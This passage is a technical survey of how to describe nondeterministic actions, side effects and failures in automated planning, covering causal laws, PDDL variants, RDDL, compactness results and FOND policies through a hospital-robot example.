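Thielscher computes the next state by applying the action's direct effect to get a provisional state, then applying causal laws one at a time until the state satisfies every constraint. His procedure also records what has changed so far. Suppose a spring joins two switches so that they can't both be closed. If one is closed and someone closes the other, the first should spring open. The procedure needs the record to determine which switch that is, because the provisional state has both closed whichever one the person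 touched.

In Thielscher's approach, the modeller supplies the constraints and a list of which facts can influence which, and a program generates the causal laws, so the modeller doesn't have to write them all by hand. For the soup, the list would include a spill's influence on the floor but not the reverse.

The modeler still has to decide which way a law runs. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, uses a predicate "Caused", which an action or another fact can trigger, as when a switch in the up position causes a lamp to be on. Grünwald objected that it isn't clear what must hold in the world for "Caused" to be true. He contrasted it with Judea Pearl's "Do", which has the definite meaning that someone intervenes and sets a variable to a value. Pearl's idea also gives a practical test of direction. Pouring the soup out by hand wets the floor,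 but wetting the floor with a hose leaves the soup in the bowl, so the law runs from the soup to the floor.

### Writing the laws down

Action languages are formal notations for describing actions and the laws of a domain. In one of the simplest, 𝒜, a modeller can only write what an action causes under given conditions. Its extension 𝒞 adds laws that hold independently of any action.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2012), in *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories*, use a language descended from 𝒞 to model a robot much like the one in the hospital. One law places any object the robot holds wherever the robot is. The action "goto" is defined only by its effect on the robot's location, and the object's change of location follows from the law. A trip to location *a* fails with probability 0.05, in which case the object doesn't arrive either, and the model doesn't need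 to state this separately. Laws can therefore propagate failures as well as side effects.

STRIPS, the older language that describes actions by the facts they add and delete, has no such laws. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a workaround that divides the facts into basic ones, which actions change, and derived ones, which a program recalculates afterwards. This works for the light, whose state depends only on the current switch positions, but not for the soup, which stays spilled after the robot levels the tray again.

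Laws also show how an action leads to an effect. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) discusses models of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with several people on it to a track with one. If the modeller writes the deaths as direct effects, both available actions look intrinsically bad. The paper recommends modelling the actions as affecting the trolley's movement and deriving the deaths from that movement.

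### Uncertain effects

Nondeterminism can enter such a model through an action or through a law. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, illustrate the first with a well-known puzzle, the bomb in the toilet. One of *p* packages contains a bomb. Dunking a package in the toilet disarms any bomb inside, but may clog the toilet. A clogged toilet takes no more packages until someone flushes it. In their language, 𝒦, the central lines are:

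```
caused -armed(P) after dunk(P).
total clogged after dunk(P).
caused unsafe if armed(P).
```

Under the first line, dunking is certain to disarm the bomb. In the second, "total" means that the toilet may be clogged or clear after dunking, unless another rule determines which. The third is a law that makes the situation unsafe as long as any package contains an armed bomb. "Dunk" therefore has a guaranteed direct effect, an uncertain side effect and an indirect effect on safety that isn't in its own description.

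Eiter and colleagues look for a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever happens. The shortest one dunks every package and flushes between dunks, which takes 2*p* − 1 actions, or five for three packages. This sequence is the same whether clogging is certain or only possible, because a fixed sequence can't depend on the state of the toilet. A policy in FOND planning could skip the flush whenever the toilet was clear.

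In these theories, an "or" inside an effect can give unintended results. McCain and Turner consider an action whose effect is "*p* or *q*", taken when both are false. It has two possible next states, one with only *p* true and one with only *q* true. The state with both true is ruled out because the effect doesn't establish either fact by itself. By the same definition, if *p* is already true and *q* is false, nothing changes because the effect already holds. So if a modeller gives "carry" the effect "the tray is in the ward or the soup is spilled", the robot in the model can never deliver a tray after a spill. It is safer to use a choice between effects, as in "causes heads or causes tails", which `oneof` expresses.

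Lin (1996), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, extends his causal approach to uncertain effects. This approach assumes as little causation as the descriptions allow, so a fact changes only if something causes it to. Lin also argues that the distinction between determinate and indeterminate actions is not absolute, since it depends largely on the level of description. Delgrande and Levesque, in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, go further and treat all nondeterminism as the agent's ignorance about a world best regarded as deterministic. A modeller doesn't need to choose between these views, because the robot has to prepare for the same next states under both.

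The situation calculus, the logic in which Reiter stated his axioms, originally could not represent an action with several possible outcomes, because an action taken in a situation leads to exactly one next situation. In 2021, De Giacomo and Lespérance introduced a simple extension, which *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) summarises. Each of the agent's actions gets an extra parameter for the environment's reaction. For example, "carry" delivers the soup if the reaction is "smooth" and spills it if the reaction is "bump". Each pair of action and reaction has one result, so Reiter's solution to the frame problem still works. The agent chooses the action and the environment chooses the reaction. The action's precondition cannot depend on the reaction, so the robot can tell whether "carry" is possible before knowing how it will turn out.

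Laws can also make an action nondeterministic even if it has only one direct effect. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* gives an abstract example that can be applied to the tray. Suppose that soup from a tipped tray lands on the floor if it doesn't land on the robot, and on the robot if it doesn't land on the floor. Tipping a full tray then has two possible next states, though the action's description contains no choice, so a modeller who looks for nondeterminism only in the actions will miss it.

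Uncertain and indirect effects are still hard to combine. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak examined the main approaches that attach causation to facts and concluded that all of them fail in domains where actions have both kinds of effect. They propose recording which facts each action may change, without forcing the change. This presumably saves the modeller less effort, since describing "carry" again requires thinking about the floor.

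### Changes the agent did not make

A visitor may shut the ward door while the robot is in the kitchen. Because none of the robot's actions caused this change, persistence keeps the door open in the model. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call such a change an exogenous event. It resembles an action, but nature or another agent triggers it, and the robot doesn't know beforehand whether it will happen.

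If the language has only actions, a modeller can add "the door may shut" to the outcomes of every action, including waiting. The planner then gets the right next states, but the shut door looks like a side effect of carrying soup. A separate description of the event keeps what the visitor does apart from what the robot does. In 𝒦, the modeller could write "total" for the door without tying it to any action, and the door might then open or shut at every step. A condition such as visiting hours would limit the changes to times when they can happen.

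Indirect effects can be hard to tell from later events. Thielscher's informal guideline is that one step of the model should cover everything that happens until someone has the chance to intervene. The soup reaching the floor is therefore part of "carry", but a nurse slipping on it ten minutes later isn't, because someone could mop first. If the modeller wrote a law by which a wet floor causes a fall, the fall would happen in the same step as the spill, and no plan could prevent it by mopping. Modelling the fall as a separate event that can occur only while the floor is wet gives the planner a reason to mop quickly.

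### Working out the next state

A planner can read the next states of a `oneof` action almost directly from its description. With laws, it has to find the states that pass a test, or apply laws until the state settles. In Thielscher's procedure, the order in which the laws apply can matter, and there may be several next states or none. Generating the laws from constraints produces exponentially many in the worst case. Thielscher expects far fewer in practice, because in large domains each constraint usually connects only a few facts.

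Lin and Soutchanski (2011), in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited*, show that even laws that form a loop can sometimes be translated into axioms of Reiter's kind, so a planner would not have to apply the laws during its search. Laws also don't necessarily make planning harder in the worst case. Eiter and colleagues prove that finding a plan that may work is PSPACE-complete in 𝒦, the same as in STRIPS-like systems. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to work without any observation is NEXPTIME-complete, which is believed to be much harder.

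Laws have exceptions, just as actions do. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses a suitcase with a spring that throws it open unless a person holds it shut. Holding it shut is an action that prevents a change, and it may fail. Similarly, a lid keeps soup in its bowl, so the law that tipping a tray spills the soup needs the condition that the bowl has no lid. If lids can come loose, the model also needs an outcome in which the lid does so.

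### Laws that block actions

Replacing the constraint about the soup with a causal law stops mopping from refilling the bowl, but it also makes mopping inapplicable, because no candidate for the next state passes the test. If the floor is dry and the soup is still spilled, the law makes the floor wet, a contradiction. If the soup is back in the bowl, the state fails because nothing caused the soup to return.

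McCain and Turner want their theory to produce preconditions that nobody wrote. In one of their examples, being dead causes a creature not to walk. An action whose effect is walking is then impossible for a dead creature, whereas a plain constraint would let the action bring it back to life. The derived precondition is correct there and wrong for the mop. The fault lies in the law about the soup, because soup wets the floor when it spills and not forever afterwards. A rule in 𝒦 can refer to the previous state, which allows a better version:

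```
caused floor_wet if soup_spilled after not soup_spilled.
```

The floor becomes wet when the soup is spilled now and wasn't a step earlier. After that, the robot is free to mop.

The same constraint can produce a side effect or a precondition, depending on how the modeller writes it. McCain and Turner borrow an example about an emperor who allows at most one of two blocks to be yellow. Suppose the second block is yellow and someone wants to paint the first one yellow too. If the law is that the blocks are always caused not to be both yellow, painting the first block changes the colour of the second. If the law is that two yellow blocks lead to a contradiction, painting the first block yellow is impossible.

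Suppose the table in the ward has room for one tray and already holds one. In the first version, delivering a second tray pushes the first one off, while in the second version the robot can't deliver the second tray. The modeller has to find out what the real robot would do, because the second version doesn't include the possibility of a tray ending up on the floor.

A law of the second kind can also remove a single outcome and leave the action applicable, as clashing effects can. If a modeller writes the hospital's rule against spilling soup as a law that makes spilled soup a contradiction, the model loses every outcome of "carry" with a spill, even though soup can still spill. The emperor's decree has the same problem, since a disobedient painter can still paint the block. A rule that someone can break belongs in the goal or in a list of states to avoid.

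## Listing every outcome or describing outcomes compactly

Flat lists of outcomes grow quickly. Suppose the tray holds nine items, including the soup, and any of them may spill or fall during the trip. Counting whether the tray arrives, "carry" now has ten yes-or-no results. If they are independent, they give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a flat list needs an entry for each one. An "and" of ten binary choices needs ten lines:

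```
:effect (and
  (oneof (tray-in-ward) (and))
  (oneof (soup-spilled) (and))
  (oneof (tea-spilled) (and))
  ; seven more lines like these
)
```

A modeller can calculate the length of the flat list without writing it out, by multiplying the numbers of alternatives under an "and" and adding them under a "oneof". For example, if items can only fall on the way to the ward, the nine choices about items belong inside the alternative where the tray arrives. That alternative has 2⁹ = 512 outcomes and staying put has one, so the total is 513. The calculation gives an upper limit, because contradictory combinations drop out and different combinations can lead to the same state.

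The length of a list of outcomes matters because many planners work only with flat lists. Muise and colleagues define an action's effects as a set of outcomes, one of which will occur, as do Yadav and Sardina in *A Declarative Approach to Compact Controllers for FOND Planning*. A compact description saves the modeller work, but somebody may still have to expand it into a list before the planner can start.

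### Rintanen's normal forms

*Expressive Equivalence of Formalisms for Planning with Sensing* (Rintanen, 2003) defines three normal forms, which are restricted ways of writing effects, and proves that every effect has an equivalent in each. The forms differ in how conditions and choices may nest.

In the "unary conditionality" form, each "when" applies to one change to one fact. The conditional spill `(when (floor-wet) (oneof (soup-spilled) (and)))` becomes `(oneof (when (floor-wet) (soup-spilled)) (and))`. In both versions, the soup can spill only if the floor is wet. Rewriting copies conditions in front of single changes, so it adds length at most proportional to the number of changes times the total length of the conditions. A planner can require this form with little drawback.

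In the "conditionality" form, conditions come before choices, which can make a description exponentially longer. Rintanen's example has *n* facts, which could be the positions of switches on a panel that the robot brushes against. The action has 2*n* alternatives, two for each switch. One moves the switch down if it was up, and the other moves it up if it was down. With ten switches there are 20 alternatives and only 11 possible next states, since at most one switch moves. The conditionality form, however, needs a separate case for each of the panel's 1,024 settings.

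The "unary nondeterminism" form is a flat list, which allows one choice between effects that contain no further choices. Rintanen shows how this list grows with an action that independently makes each of *n* facts true or false, like *n* coin flips. In his lecture slides, he writes out the flat list, in which every entry has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The list can't be shorter, because each entry leads to one next state and the action has 2ⁿ possible next states.

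Each of the two forms that can require long descriptions works well on the other's bad example. The panel is already a flat list of 20 entries, and the coin flips contain no conditions that would have to move. A developer who builds a planner around one of these forms is choosing which actions will need long descriptions.

### Four languages compared

Scheck and colleagues compare nondeterministic PDDL with three other languages. They require a translation to use the same facts and give exactly the same next states from every state. All four languages can describe every nondeterministic action, so they differ only in how long their descriptions are and how hard it is to answer questions about those descriptions.

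| Language | Form of a description | What it describes briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic STRIPS | Conditions, each with its own flat list of alternatives | Independent choices |
| Nondeterministic PDDL | "and", "when" and "oneof", nested in any order | Choices inside other choices |
| PDDL with sequencing | The same, plus "first A, then B" | Effects that depend on earlier results |
| Action theory | A logical formula about values before and after | Relations between facts, such as two facts ending up equal |

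Nondeterministic STRIPS is less restrictive than Rintanen's flat list, but the ten choices for the tray still take ten lines. Each line contributes one alternative when its condition holds, and here all ten conditions are always true.

*A KC Map for Variants of Nondeterministic PDDL* (Scheck, Niveau and Zanuttini, 2022) gives an example of side effects that suits nested PDDL. A car hits an obstacle, which may flatten a tyre. At high speed the collision may also dent the bumper, block a door and make the tank leak, and without a traffic barrier the car may turn over. The description follows the order in which a person would explain the accident, with the consequences of high speed nested under that condition.

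The same paper illustrates sequencing with an action that randomly sets *n* facts, one at a time, while another fact tracks whether the number of true ones is even. The action ends by discarding every run in which that number is odd. For ten facts, a description with about ten steps produces 512 combinations. Without sequencing, according to the paper, the description would have to list them all. For the hospital robot, sequencing would suit a chain in which the soup may spill, the robot may slip if the floor is wet, and the other items may fall if the robot slips.

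Every description in nondeterministic STRIPS is also a PDDL description, and every PDDL description is also valid in PDDL with sequencing. An action theory can be translated into PDDL in polynomial time. The translation replaces "or" with "oneof" and adds to each statement about one fact a free choice of values for all the others. In the opposite direction, Scheck and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some PDDL descriptions have no equivalent action theory of polynomial size, and that some descriptions with sequencing have no equivalent plain PDDL description of polynomial size.

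Short descriptions can be harder to use. While searching, a planner repeatedly needs to know whether an action can lead from one state to another and whether it is applicable at all:

| Language | Is this a possible next state? | Is the action applicable? |
|---|---|---|
| Action theory | linear time | NP-complete |
| Nondeterministic STRIPS | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nondeterministic PDDL | NP-complete | NP-complete |
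| PDDL with sequencing, written out in full | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| PDDL with sequencing, repeated parts stored once | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In an action theory, a program can check whether a state is a possible next state by putting the old and new values into the formula and evaluating it. In the other languages, it has to find a combination of choices that produces the new state. This is easy for the tray, because each choice affects a different fact, but it becomes hard when many choices can change the same facts. Checking whether an action is applicable is hard even in an action theory, because the program has to find a next state that satisfies the formula.

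The last row of the table covers descriptions that define a part once and refer to it repeatedly. If "bump 1" means two bumps in sequence, "bump 2" means "bump 1" twice, and so on, ten definitions describe 1,024 bumps, each with its own random result. When the modeller writes out every repetition instead, the number of steps can't exceed the length of the description, so sequencing makes descriptions shorter without making these questions harder in the worst case.

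Scheck and colleagues (2022) also consider a negation operator, which gives exactly the next states that a description excludes. They suggest combining "drive" with the negation of the collision to model a car with built-in collision avoidance. This description assumes that the collision avoidance never fails. Adding negation makes it PSPACE-complete to test whether a given state is a possible next state.

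### Why some descriptions must be long

Multiplying out a nested description gives a long flat one, but that doesn't prove that every flat description is long. Suppose again that items fall only on the way to the ward. The following version has no choice inside another choice:

```
(and
  (oneof (tray-in-ward)
         (and (not (soup-spilled)) (not (tea-spilled)) ...))
  (oneof (soup-spilled) (and))
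  (oneof (tea-spilled) (and))
  ...)
```

If the tray stays put, the first choice also makes every item unspilled. Nondeterministic PDDL discards combinations that contradict this by spilling an item, so exactly 513 outcomes remain. The trick works only if nothing has spilled yet, because otherwise a failed attempt to carry the tray would put the soup back in the bowl. Even so, it means that a proof that the description must grow has to cover every possible way of writing the action, including odd ones.

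Scheck and colleagues construct an action to show that some PDDL descriptions have no short equivalent among action theories. The action's outcomes encode the same hard problem as their proof about applicability, which is to decide whether some assignment satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. For *n* variables, the number of possible clauses is proportional to *n*³. The model has one fact per possible clause, and each state represents the formula made of the clauses whose facts are true. All the facts are false at the start.

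The action chooses true or false for each variable. For each clause that these values satisfy, it then chooses whether to make the clause's fact true. A state that represents a formula is a possible next state exactly when the formula is satisfiable, because the chosen values satisfy every clause in the resulting formula, and the action can produce any satisfiable formula by choosing values that satisfy it.

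The PDDL description of this action has polynomial size. If a short action theory also existed, testing a next state against it would take linear time, which would give a fast way to decide whether any formula with *n* variables is satisfiable. One prepared theory for each *n* would then be enough to solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The argument holds no matter how long the translation is allowed to take.

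The 2022 paper shows, without relying on any unproven assumption, that PDDL can describe some actions more compactly than nondeterministic STRIPS if descriptions store repeated parts once. One such action starts with *n* false facts and makes at least half of them true, as if at least half the items fell off the tray. PDDL can describe this action in polynomial size. A short description in nondeterministic STRIPS would give a short logical circuit, with a fixed number of layers, for deciding whether at least half of the inputs are true. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that no such circuit exists. How the two languages compare when descriptions are written out in full appears to remain open.

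Scheck and colleagues also show, under the same kind of assumption, that a precondition written as a separate formula can be far longer than the action's description. An action that is inapplicable when its effects contradict each other may therefore have no short precondition that a modeller could write down and check.

### What happens to facts nobody mentions

PDDL keeps omitted facts unchanged, while an action theory lets them change, so the same oversight causes opposite errors. If the modeller forgets that "carry" can knock the ward door shut, PDDL rules out that side effect. An action theory allows it, but also allows changes to everything else the formula omits. With twenty omitted facts, each intended outcome becomes 2²⁰ (over a million) next states, and the planner will probably find no policy that works in all of them. The modeller can see that failure, but may not notice the missing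 side effect in PDDL until the door shuts during execution.

To rule out the unwanted changes, the modeller has to state in the action theory which facts each action leaves unchanged. For a fact that "carry" never affects, one statement that its value stays the same is enough. With 50 facts and 20 actions that each affect two facts, this takes 960 statements. Facts that change only in some outcomes also need a condition. In the action theory for the hunter and the rabbit, one of the formula's three parts is there only to specify that nothing changes unless the rabbit is in sight and the rifle is loaded.

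*Explicit Representations of Persistency for Propositional Action Theories* (Scheck, Niveau and Zanuttini, 2021) adds an operator that states that chosen facts persist in chosen parts of a description. In the paper's example, someone leaves a bicycle at a garage to have one wheel repaired, without knowing which one. Repairing the back wheel may change the gears, and neither repair affects the brakes. The modeller therefore states that the brakes persist throughout the description, but that the gears persist only when the front wheel is repaired. Stating that the gears persist throughout would rule out the side effect of repairing the back wheel.

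A program can remove this operator in polynomial time by replacing each use with a formula that requires every protected fact to keep its value unless the description explicitly changes it. Removing the operator therefore makes a description at most polynomially longer. The unavoidable growth in translating PDDL must have another source, apparently the way "and" combines choices whose alternatives exclude each other.

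The same paper studies another operator, which keeps only the next states that change as little as possible. This operator can shorten descriptions further, but it risks removing side effects. For example, if the formula allows the soup either to spill or to stay in the bowl, the operator eliminates the spill because staying in the bowl is the smaller change.

The modeller can exempt such facts from minimal change. In the paper's example of driving home from work, a flat tyre and an engine failure are exempt, while arriving home is not. A driver who leaves work with a good engine and good tyres has four possible next states: home with no fault, or still at work with a flat tyre, a failed engine or both. The exemptions keep all three failure outcomes possible. Checking whether a given state is a possible next state becomes coNP-complete if the operator applies once to the whole description,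 and PSPACE-complete if uses of it can be nested.

### Splitting one action into several

The exponential growth in Rintanen's examples depends on replacing one action with one action. Rintanen notes that a modeller can avoid it by using several actions, if the plan doesn't have to keep its structure. The robot would then "carry" in ten small steps, each with one binary choice, and extra facts would record which step comes next:

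```
(:action carry-2
  :precondition (stage-1)
  :effect (and
    (oneof (soup-spilled) (and))
    (not (stage-1)) (stage-2)))
```

Splitting an action into ten steps with two outcomes each means writing down 20 outcomes instead of 1,024. Keller and Eyerich (2011), in *A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning*, give a complete procedure for doing this and prove that it preserves the planning problem. Their procedure also prevents some mistakes that are easy to make when splitting an action by hand.

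All other actions must require that no "carry" is in progress, or the robot could do something else between the arrival of the tray and the possible spill. The goal must require this too. Suppose the goal is that the tray is in the ward and the soup is in the bowl, and the first step of "carry" decides whether the tray arrives. Without the extra requirement, a policy reaches the goal as soon as the tray arrives and never takes the step in which the soup might spill. The planner would then wrongly report that the policy delivers the soup reliably.

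Conditions cause another problem because a later step may test a fact that an earlier step has changed. Suppose spilled soup wets the floor, and tea spills only if the floor is wet. The original action tests the floor before anything spills, but the tea step would test it after the soup has landed. Keller and Eyerich begin each action with a step that copies the old values, and later conditions test the copies. This adds a step to each action and a second copy of every fact.

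Splitting an action makes plans longer. One "carry" becomes ten steps, or eleven with the copying step. Keller and Eyerich assign the action's full cost to its first step and zero to the others, so total costs stay correct, but a planner that counts steps will get different results. Scheck and colleagues exclude extra facts from their translations for a similar reason, to preserve the number and length of plans. Splitting does preserve fairness, because each intermediate state records the results so far. If the robot starts the same "carry" from the same state infinitely often, every combination of results still occurs infinitely often.

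Similar results hold for probabilistic languages. *Probabilistic Effects*, a description of PPDDL, says that nesting doesn't let a modeller express anything new but can make a description exponentially shorter. It also says that any PPDDL action can be translated into a set of simple probabilistic STRIPS actions with at most polynomial growth. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman finds that several representations can be converted into one another with at most a polynomial increase in size and in the number of steps.

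Keller and Eyerich tested their procedure on the Canadian Traveller's Problem, in which roads may be blocked and a traveller discovers this only on reaching one end of the road. Each move can reveal the condition of several roads at once, so it has many combinations of results. They counted the deterministic actions that a planner would need with a separate action for each combination and with splitting:

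| Places on the map | Original actions | One action per combination | Split actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 6,008 | 1,122 |
| 50 | 278 | 29,744 | 3,550 |
| 100 | 568 | 55,160 | 7,348 |

The split actions were also shorter, with 3.7 effects on average compared with 22 to 25. The experiment measured only the model's size, not how quickly a planner solved it. It also used a problem with many simultaneous results, and Keller and Eyerich say that the standard competition problems of the time made little use of such results.

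### One rule for each fact

A factored model describes the next value of each fact separately, so ten facts need ten rules, however many combinations they produce. A dynamic Bayesian network is a probabilistic factored model. It shows which current values influence each next value and gives the probabilities for each case. The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL) lets modellers write such networks for whole classes of objects. *RDDL Language Description*, from the documentation of the pyRDDLGym software toolkit, describes a model as a set of functions that determine the next values from the current state and the actions, sometimes using intermediate variables.

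In simplified notation, with a prime for the next value and invented probabilities, "carry" might look like this:

```
moved         = carry and chance(0.9)
tray-in-ward' = tray-in-ward or moved
soup-spilled' = soup-spilled or (moved and chance(0.1))
tea-spilled'  = tea-spilled or (moved and chance(0.2))
door-open'    = door-open
```

"Moved" is an intermediate variable that links the results for the tray and the soup. Without it, the two results would be independent, and soup could spill during an attempt in which the tray never moved. Having to add such links is one drawback of a factored model. Another is that the rules can become long if a fact depends on many others, since a full table for a fact with *k* yes-or-no influences has 2ᵏ rows.

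The last line specifies that the door stays as it was. Each fact has its own rule, so the modeller has to write one even for a fact that doesn't change. This takes more work than PDDL's automatic persistence, but it can prompt the modeller to consider whether carrying a tray could shut the door.

Factored models work particularly well for changes the agent doesn't cause. A tutorial announcement from ICAPS (2014), a conference on automated planning, describes independence among complex effects as an RDDL feature that is important for exogenous events. If visitors can open or shut any of fifty doors at every step, fifty rules, one per door, cover all 2⁵⁰ combinations. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Lab AAAI 2024 Part 1* (2024) gives wildfire as an example of a problem that PPDDL cannot express. A modeller without probabilities can keep the same structure and replace each random outcome with a nondeterministic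 one, but then needs a planner that accepts such models.

### What planners do with the description

Many FOND planners start with all-outcomes determinisation, which replaces each nondeterministic action with one deterministic action per outcome. With its original four outcomes, "carry" becomes four actions, including "carry with clean delivery" and "carry with a spill in the kitchen". A classical planner can choose among them, so it will normally choose the clean delivery. The resulting plan is only a weak solution, because the robot can't choose the outcome.

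PR2, a planner by Muise and colleagues, builds a strong cyclic policy from such plans. For each action in a plan, it collects the states that the action's other outcomes lead to. It then connects each of these states to the existing solution or finds a new plan from there. If it reaches a dead end, it records which actions could lead there and forbids them in the relevant states. It repeats this process until the policy is strong cyclic or it can't find a better one.

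For a tray with ten independent results, determinisation turns "carry" into 1,024 deterministic actions, and each use of "carry" in a plan leaves up to 1,023 other next states to deal with. Splitting the action into small steps avoids the large number of actions, but the plan must still deal with the other next states because the robot can end up in any of the 1,024 states once the steps are complete.

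PR2 reduces the second difficulty by storing only the facts that matter for the rest of the plan. If the goal is just that the tray is in the ward, the 1,024 next states fall into two groups, and it makes no difference which items fell. All ten facts matter if the robot has to pick up every fallen item, but the policy can still be short because the robot can deal with the soup, then the tea, and so on.

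PR2 outperformed four leading planners in 17 of 18 test domains. This is good evidence that determinisation works on problems that people could write as ordinary lists of outcomes, but it is probably weak evidence about actions with dozens of independent side effects.

Yadav and Sardina describe a planning problem as logical constraints, without determinising it, and use a general solver to find a controller, a small machine that selects the agent's next action. One controller state can cover exponentially many states of the model. But each controller state has a separate link for every outcome of its action, so a "carry" with 1,024 outcomes needs 1,024 links. In their experiments, planners of this type did worse than search-based ones on problems where nondeterminism posed little risk, and better where many classical plans looked promising but could not be extended to a full policy.

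Other planners use decision diagrams. A decision diagram represents a formula as a graph that tests one fact after another and merges identical parts. A planner can use one diagram to represent all the transitions of an action and others to represent large sets of states. The first FOND planner, MBP, used model checking, a technique for verifying hardware and software that often relies on such diagrams. The ten results of "carry" give a small diagram because they are independent, so the diagram can test each fact without keeping separate branches for the values of earlier facts.

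This advantage is limited because some short PDDL actions, including the one that generates satisfiable formulas, have no short diagram. Scheck and colleagues point out that decision diagrams are a restricted kind of action theory, so their result about PDDL also applies to diagrams. They suggest developing planners that work directly on the PDDL description, or asking experts to write action theories from the start.

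### Choosing a description

A modeller should first calculate the number of combinations. For a dozen outcomes or fewer, a flat list is usually the best choice, because most planners accept it and a colleague can check each entry. A flat list is usually best for more outcomes too if they mostly exclude one another, since a compact description would not be much shorter.

The modeller should write independent results as separate choices under an "and", and nest any dependent choice inside the one it depends on. They should then check whether the planner expands this description into a flat list of outcomes. If it does, and the list runs into the hundreds, splitting the action is safer than deleting outcomes to shrink the file. Many of the side effects people care about are facts the goal doesn't mention, so leaving out a fact to halve the list can lose one of them, even if no later action mentions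 it either.

Sequencing is worth using for chains of accidents if the planner supports it. An action theory suits a modeller who knows how the facts before and after an action are related but not the process in between, as long as someone checks the persistence statements. If many things can change independently at every step, especially when the agent does nothing, a factored model will usually be the shortest.

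## Choosing how many failures a plan must survive

The more failures a modeller lists, the less likely it is that any plan can handle them all. If the hospital robot has to pick up the tray with a gripper that may fail to grasp it on any attempt, no strong policy exists, for the same reason as with a tray that may never leave the kitchen.

Standard test problems have the same difficulty. In *FONDANT*, a paper about a planner of that name, Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) looked for strong policies in two families of 15 problems each. None of the air-travel problems had one, and only three of the flat-tyre problems did. Before comparing planners, they deleted the outcomes in which a travel action does nothing and the outcome in which changing a tyre fails. All 15 travel problems and 12 of the tyre problems then had strong policies. Deleting failures is reasonable in a speed test, but a hospital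 that did so would get a guarantee that holds only while the gripper works.

A weak policy promises too little, because it can leave out what the robot should do when the gripper comes up empty.

Strong cyclic policies allow retries but depend on fairness. In their 2019 paper on fairness, Aminof and colleagues describe the idea as trial and error with a finite amount of bad luck. That suits a gripper that sometimes slips, but a jammed gripper will fail on every retry. Recording the jam as a new fact, as with the broken wheel, removes the false guarantee that retrying will eventually work. But unless the robot can get help, it also removes every strong cyclic policy, because the jam is then a dead end.

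### Fair and unfair actions

One reply is to assume fairness only where it is plausible. In *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, Geffner and Geffner (2018) let the modeller label each action as fair or unfair. An unfair action may produce the same outcome forever. A policy is a solution if it reaches the goal on every execution that respects the labels. They call this dual planning, with strong and strong cyclic planning as its two extremes.

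Their example places an agent and an adversary on opposite sides of a grid with three rows and two columns. The agent must cross to the adversary's side. On each turn it can try to move up or down, which shifts it by zero, one or two cells, and the adversary moves by at most one cell. Only the agent's moves are fair. The solution is for the agent to keep moving up and down until it is two rows away from the adversary, and then cross, since the adversary is too far away to block it. Waiting for the adversary to step aside would not work, because it might never do so.

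Suppose the robot can also call a porter, who always delivers the tray. A failed grip leaves the state unchanged, so a policy based only on the state must either keep trying the gripper for as long as it fails or call the porter without trying it. If the gripper is labelled unfair, only the second policy is a solution, so we can't use the label to specify that a few attempts are worthwhile.

Rodriguez and colleagues extend FOND planning to FOND+, which makes fairness conditional. The modeller writes assumptions of the form A/B, where A and B are separate sets of actions. An action in A behaves fairly in a state that keeps recurring, provided the execution contains only finitely many actions from B. For example, if A contains "mop" and B contains "carry", the modeller assumes that repeated mopping eventually dries the floor as long as the robot doesn't keep carrying soup across it.

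FOND+ covers strong, strong cyclic and dual planning, as well as problems about quantities that go up and down. Rodriguez and colleagues show that it is in NEXPTIME, but leave open whether it is in EXPTIME, as ordinary FOND planning is. Its conditions concern what happens infinitely often, so they can't express the assumption that the gripper will fail at most twice.

### Best-effort policies

Another approach requires no guarantee and excludes only policies that are clearly worse than some alternative. Here, an environment is a rule that determines which outcome occurs after every possible history. One policy dominates another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds in at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it.

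Best-effort policies always exist. Aminof and colleagues build one by combining a strong policy with a weak one. The agent follows the strong policy in states that have one, and the weak policy in states that have only a weak one. In the remaining states the goal is unreachable, so the agent can take any action. If the starting state has a strong policy, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong ones.

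The planner FONDANT answered 46 of 47 best-effort test problems, compared with 34 for an earlier tool. It classified 36 as having a strong policy, eight as having only a weak one and two as hopeless. On the 34 problems that both tools answered, FONDANT took 0.3 seconds on average and the earlier tool took 75. The time needed to compute a best-effort policy is therefore not much of an objection to using one.

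A more serious objection is that the best-effort standard is very permissive. Suppose the robot must deliver the soup without spilling it and can put on a lid that prevents spills. The lid lets the robot retry as often as it needs to, whereas a single spill ruins the delivery. Yet carrying the soup without a lid is also a best-effort policy. The policy of using the lid doesn't dominate it, because in one possible environment the tray arrives safely on the first attempt without a lid and never moves with one.

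### Counting faults

Jensen and colleagues require a plan to survive only a limited number of faults. They compare this to boarding a twin-engine aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both. A plan is *n*-fault tolerant if it reaches the goal on every execution with at most *n* faults.

The modeller divides each action's outcomes into one primary effect, the normal result, and secondary effects, the faults. For "carry", the primary effect is the clean delivery. The secondary effects could be the other three outcomes, in which case a messy delivery counts as a fault even though the tray arrives. Any outcome the modeller marks as a fault is an exceptional outcome, and the number of faults a plan must survive is its fault budget.

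To find such a plan, Jensen and colleagues add a fault counter to the state. Write *s* →ₐ *s*′ if the primary effect of action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and *s* ⇝ₐ *s*′ if a secondary effect does. For a budget of *n*, the states of the new problem are pairs (*s*, *f*), where *f* is a number from 0 to *n*. The action *a* can lead from (*s*, *f*) to (*s*′, *f*′) in two cases:

- *s* →ₐ *s*′ and *f*′ = *f*
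- *s* ⇝ₐ *s*′, *f* < *n* and *f*′ = *f* + 1

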